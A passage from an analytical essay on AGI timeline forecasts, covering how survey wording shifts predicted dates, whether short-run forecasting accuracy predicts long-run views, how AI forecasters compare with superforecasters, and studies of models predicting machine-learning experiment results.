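The February date deserves the least trust. It depends on a small and unusual share of the model's simulations, because such a large speed-up was very unlikely under the model. In a typical simulation from this group, AI had already matched the median researcher's research taste by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the clumsy choices agents made in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, although Anthropic's internal models may be better.

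All of these methods also rely heavily on evidence about one company. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, then AI multiplies the pace of progress by at most about 1.5, and the forecast dates should be later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

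### How far the definition moves the date

AI Impacts' survey is the most extreme example of how much wording matters. Besides asking about every task, it asked some participants when machines would be able to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls full automation of labour. The date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for every task.

The order makes no sense if respondents read both questions literally. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so full automation should come no later. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because both questions are about what machines could do. Respondents who read "occupation" probably picture a surgeon or a plumber being replaced, while those who read "task" think of something smaller.

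*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to how the questions were framed. It also warns that surveys of researchers may attract those most optimistic about AI. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, so the wording seems to be the bigger problem.

Definitions also matter on Metaculus, though by years rather than decades. Earlier in 2026, its forecast was September 2027 for "weakly general" AI, which needs no robotics, and November 2030 for the full version. On another question, the median forecast was that the first superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weak AGI. That would be January 2030, ten months before an AI that can pass the full test. These forecasts seem inconsistent, since a superintelligence should be able to pass a test for general AI,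 but medians don't add up exactly and far fewer people answered the question on superintelligence.

But definitions can't explain the gap between AI Futures and LEAP. AI Futures' milestone is harder because it requires beating top experts, while LEAP's requires beating only the 90th-percentile professional. Anyone who gives the harder milestone a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028 should expect LEAP's to come at least as soon, unless the system is too expensive or its maker doesn't sell it. LEAP's median expert gave only about a 20% chance of reaching its milestone by 2039.

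Some of the gap may come from timing. LEAP's panellists answered in spring, before the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's study of Anthropic. AI Futures' dates were also later in spring than they are now, but they were still much earlier than 2050, so the two groups also disagree about what will happen.

### Does a good short-run record help?

The organizers of the 2022 tournament hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not differ notably from the others in their views of the long-term risks.

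The test could have missed a real but modest link. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to count as significant, and the threshold is higher if some of them skipped questions. Luck also weakens the measured correlation. If half of the variation in people's accuracy was luck, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √0.5

so a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only 0.14. The 38 settled questions also covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and someone who understands one of these subjects may know little about another.

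On AI alone, there is a hint of a link. Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to the AI results that had occurred by 2025. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with the experts' 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. People who expect AGI to come late will therefore get little support from outcomes like this until many years have passed.

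AI Digest's 2025 survey allows a more direct comparison, since all of its questions were about AI. Epoch AI split the respondents by whether they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People with earlier dates tended to predict higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath. High forecasts would have been more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others, so the errors may have roughly cancelled out. Even the group with later dates was optimistic by most standards. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so the survey provides little evidence about people who expect them in 2060 or never.

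More fundamentally, two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Suppose both think that Epoch's capabilities index is at 165 and will rise by 15 points a year. If AGI requires a score of T, the wait is

years to AGI = (T − 165) / 15

Two people can both forecast a score of 180 next year and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. One thinks AGI requires a score of 200 and expects it in a little over two years, while the other thinks it requires 465 and expects it in 20 years. If the score is 180 next year, neither has any reason to change their mind about AGI.

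When Lifland and Ege Erdil compared views, Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil expected it to take several decades. Epoch AI gives a reason for caution even about benchmarks that test machine-learning research. RE-Bench tasks have clear feedback and few things happening at once, but real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks in parallel.

The AI Futures Project has the same difficulty with METR's measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that nobody knows what time horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. The group therefore began extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which is closer to what it wants to predict but harder to measure. It also applies the word "naively" to the inference that AI Digest's respondents must be right about human-level AI because they were right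 about benchmarks.

A short-run record is therefore useful mainly for short-run forecasts. For the next year or two, people who extended recent trends deserve more weight than the expert panels' medians, which have mostly been too low. For AGI, the same record gives good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain that it is decades away, because much of what such people expected to take years has already happened. The record doesn't show that AI Futures is right about 2027. In February, AI Futures calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

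Even a small amount of trust in the early dates makes a large difference to the overall chance. Suppose a reader puts 10% weight on AI Futures, taking 50% as its chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, and 90% weight on forecasters who put that chance at 1%. The combined probability is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% ≈ 6%

and nearly all of it comes from AI Futures. Doubling its weight to 20% raises the result to about 11%. For decisions about the next two years, it matters more how seriously to take the earliest forecast than whether the experts' median should be 2045 or 2055.

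The forecasts are not independent. Metaculus users list the AI Futures update as a key factor on the site's AGI question. If METR's estimate for Anthropic turns out to be too high, several forecasts may shift to later dates together.

### AI systems as forecasters

People can now also ask AI systems for forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

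The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. Overall, it was less accurate than the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%, so the evidence that they have caught up is weaker.

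This was earlier than even superforecasters had expected. In a LEAP survey published in February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. The survey asked about beating the score, however, not just matching it. After the survey, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) still reported that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on market questions.

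Good Judgment sells forecasts by its professional superforecasters to governments and companies, so it loses business if clients decide that AI is as good, but its objections are still worth considering. Its *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone, although research has found that they do better in teams, and they rarely updated their answers. They also answered different questions from today's AI systems, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute itself says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

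Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* tested this idea on 527 ForecastBench forecasters and found that 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored better than that, but not by enough to show that they were better forecasters than the market. If all 527 were as good as the market, about 26 would still appear to beat it at the usual 5% significance level, so a fair test needs a stricter threshold. A copied forecast is still useful to someone who only wants an accurate number, but it adds nothing to what the market already shows.

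Some of Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. It recounts a *Financial Times* test in which an AI only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment argues that superforecasters did better in September 2025 because they held at 100% on a cut while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but the gain on one question is tiny, since a forecast of 92% has a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100%. A forecaster who habitually says 100% will also eventually be badly wrong.

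Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having both sides answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best AI systems did against ten professional forecasters:

| Season | AI team's score per question, relative to the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
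| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Within a year of mid-2025, the AI systems had almost caught up, although extending this series at that point would have predicted that they would fall further behind. The summer gap is far from significant (p = 0.935), but that p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either side could really be ahead by around six. The spring estimate is more precise, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a range from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead.

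Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual AI system in the summer. The choice of systems matters too, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville changed his mind in August, a year after writing that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to both people and AI. De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in AI forecasters looking good, the opposite of Good Judgment's interest. Still, Metaculus's own results broadly agree with his account.

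Even so, AI systems are not necessarily good at forecasting AI. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). OpenAI announced its result on Navier–Stokes, one of those problems, in September. An AI that searches for existing forecasts and market prices will tend to repeat their mistakes, and these have mostly been underestimates of AI progress.

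Alexander also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The specialists he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. This weakness matters for policy because predicting how a pause would affect the date of AGI, for example, requires a conditional forecast.

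### Can models predict machine-learning results?

The narrower skill of choosing which experiments to run and stopping unpromising ones may matter more for the pace of progress. An AI that did this well would save researchers a lot of computing power. Two papers from late 2026 tested parts of this skill.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed models the first 20% of real training runs, along with their settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The score compares a model's error with the error from assuming that the last observed value will not change:

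skill = 1 − (model's error / error from assuming no change)

A score of 0 means no gain over that assumption, and 1 is a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, so its error was about a third of the assumption's. A conventional curve-fitting program that knew nothing about the experiment scored 0.62, so little of the model's score can be credited to understanding the experiment. On the much noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13.

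The models' predictions clearly drew on some knowledge of training. In one test, pairs of runs differed by a code change that took effect only after the part the models could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead when the visible part ended was right only 46% of the time. But no method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

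Zhao's team also tried to predict the progress of AI agents doing research. For a single agent's run, the forecasts were no better than assuming that its score would not change. Agents may improve in sudden steps when they find a good idea, and these steps can't be predicted from the earlier part of a curve. But a model given several runs on each task could rank the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come.

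In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much an idea would change a program's score. Language models had proposed the ideas for eight machine-learning tasks. Half the ideas were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3.

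The paper concludes that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But any forecaster with imperfect information will seem too cautious about the largest results, because some of them were partly luck. It is fairer to start from the prediction and ask how large the change turned out to be. For a straight-line fit, this is the R² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report:

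0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

On average, the actual changes were about 80% as large as Opus 5.5 predicted and 62% as large as Kimi K3 predicted, with the other three models in between. By this measure, all five models overestimated the changes.

People can make the same mistake when they judge human forecasters by the year's most surprising breakthroughs. Even good forecasts will look too low if people check only the cases where AI did unexpectedly well. Results on questions that organizers wrote in advance, such as those in the 2022 tournament, are much better evidence that people underestimated AI.

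An R² of 0.49 could still be useful to a laboratory with more ideas than computing power. Under a simple statistical model, a laboratory that chose Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea without running any experiments would get about 70% of the gain from the best idea. Bansal's team did not have human researchers predict the same results, so it is unclear whether a good engineer would do better. AI Futures' forecast for 2027 depends on that comparison, because it assumes that models' research taste will soon exceed that of the best people.
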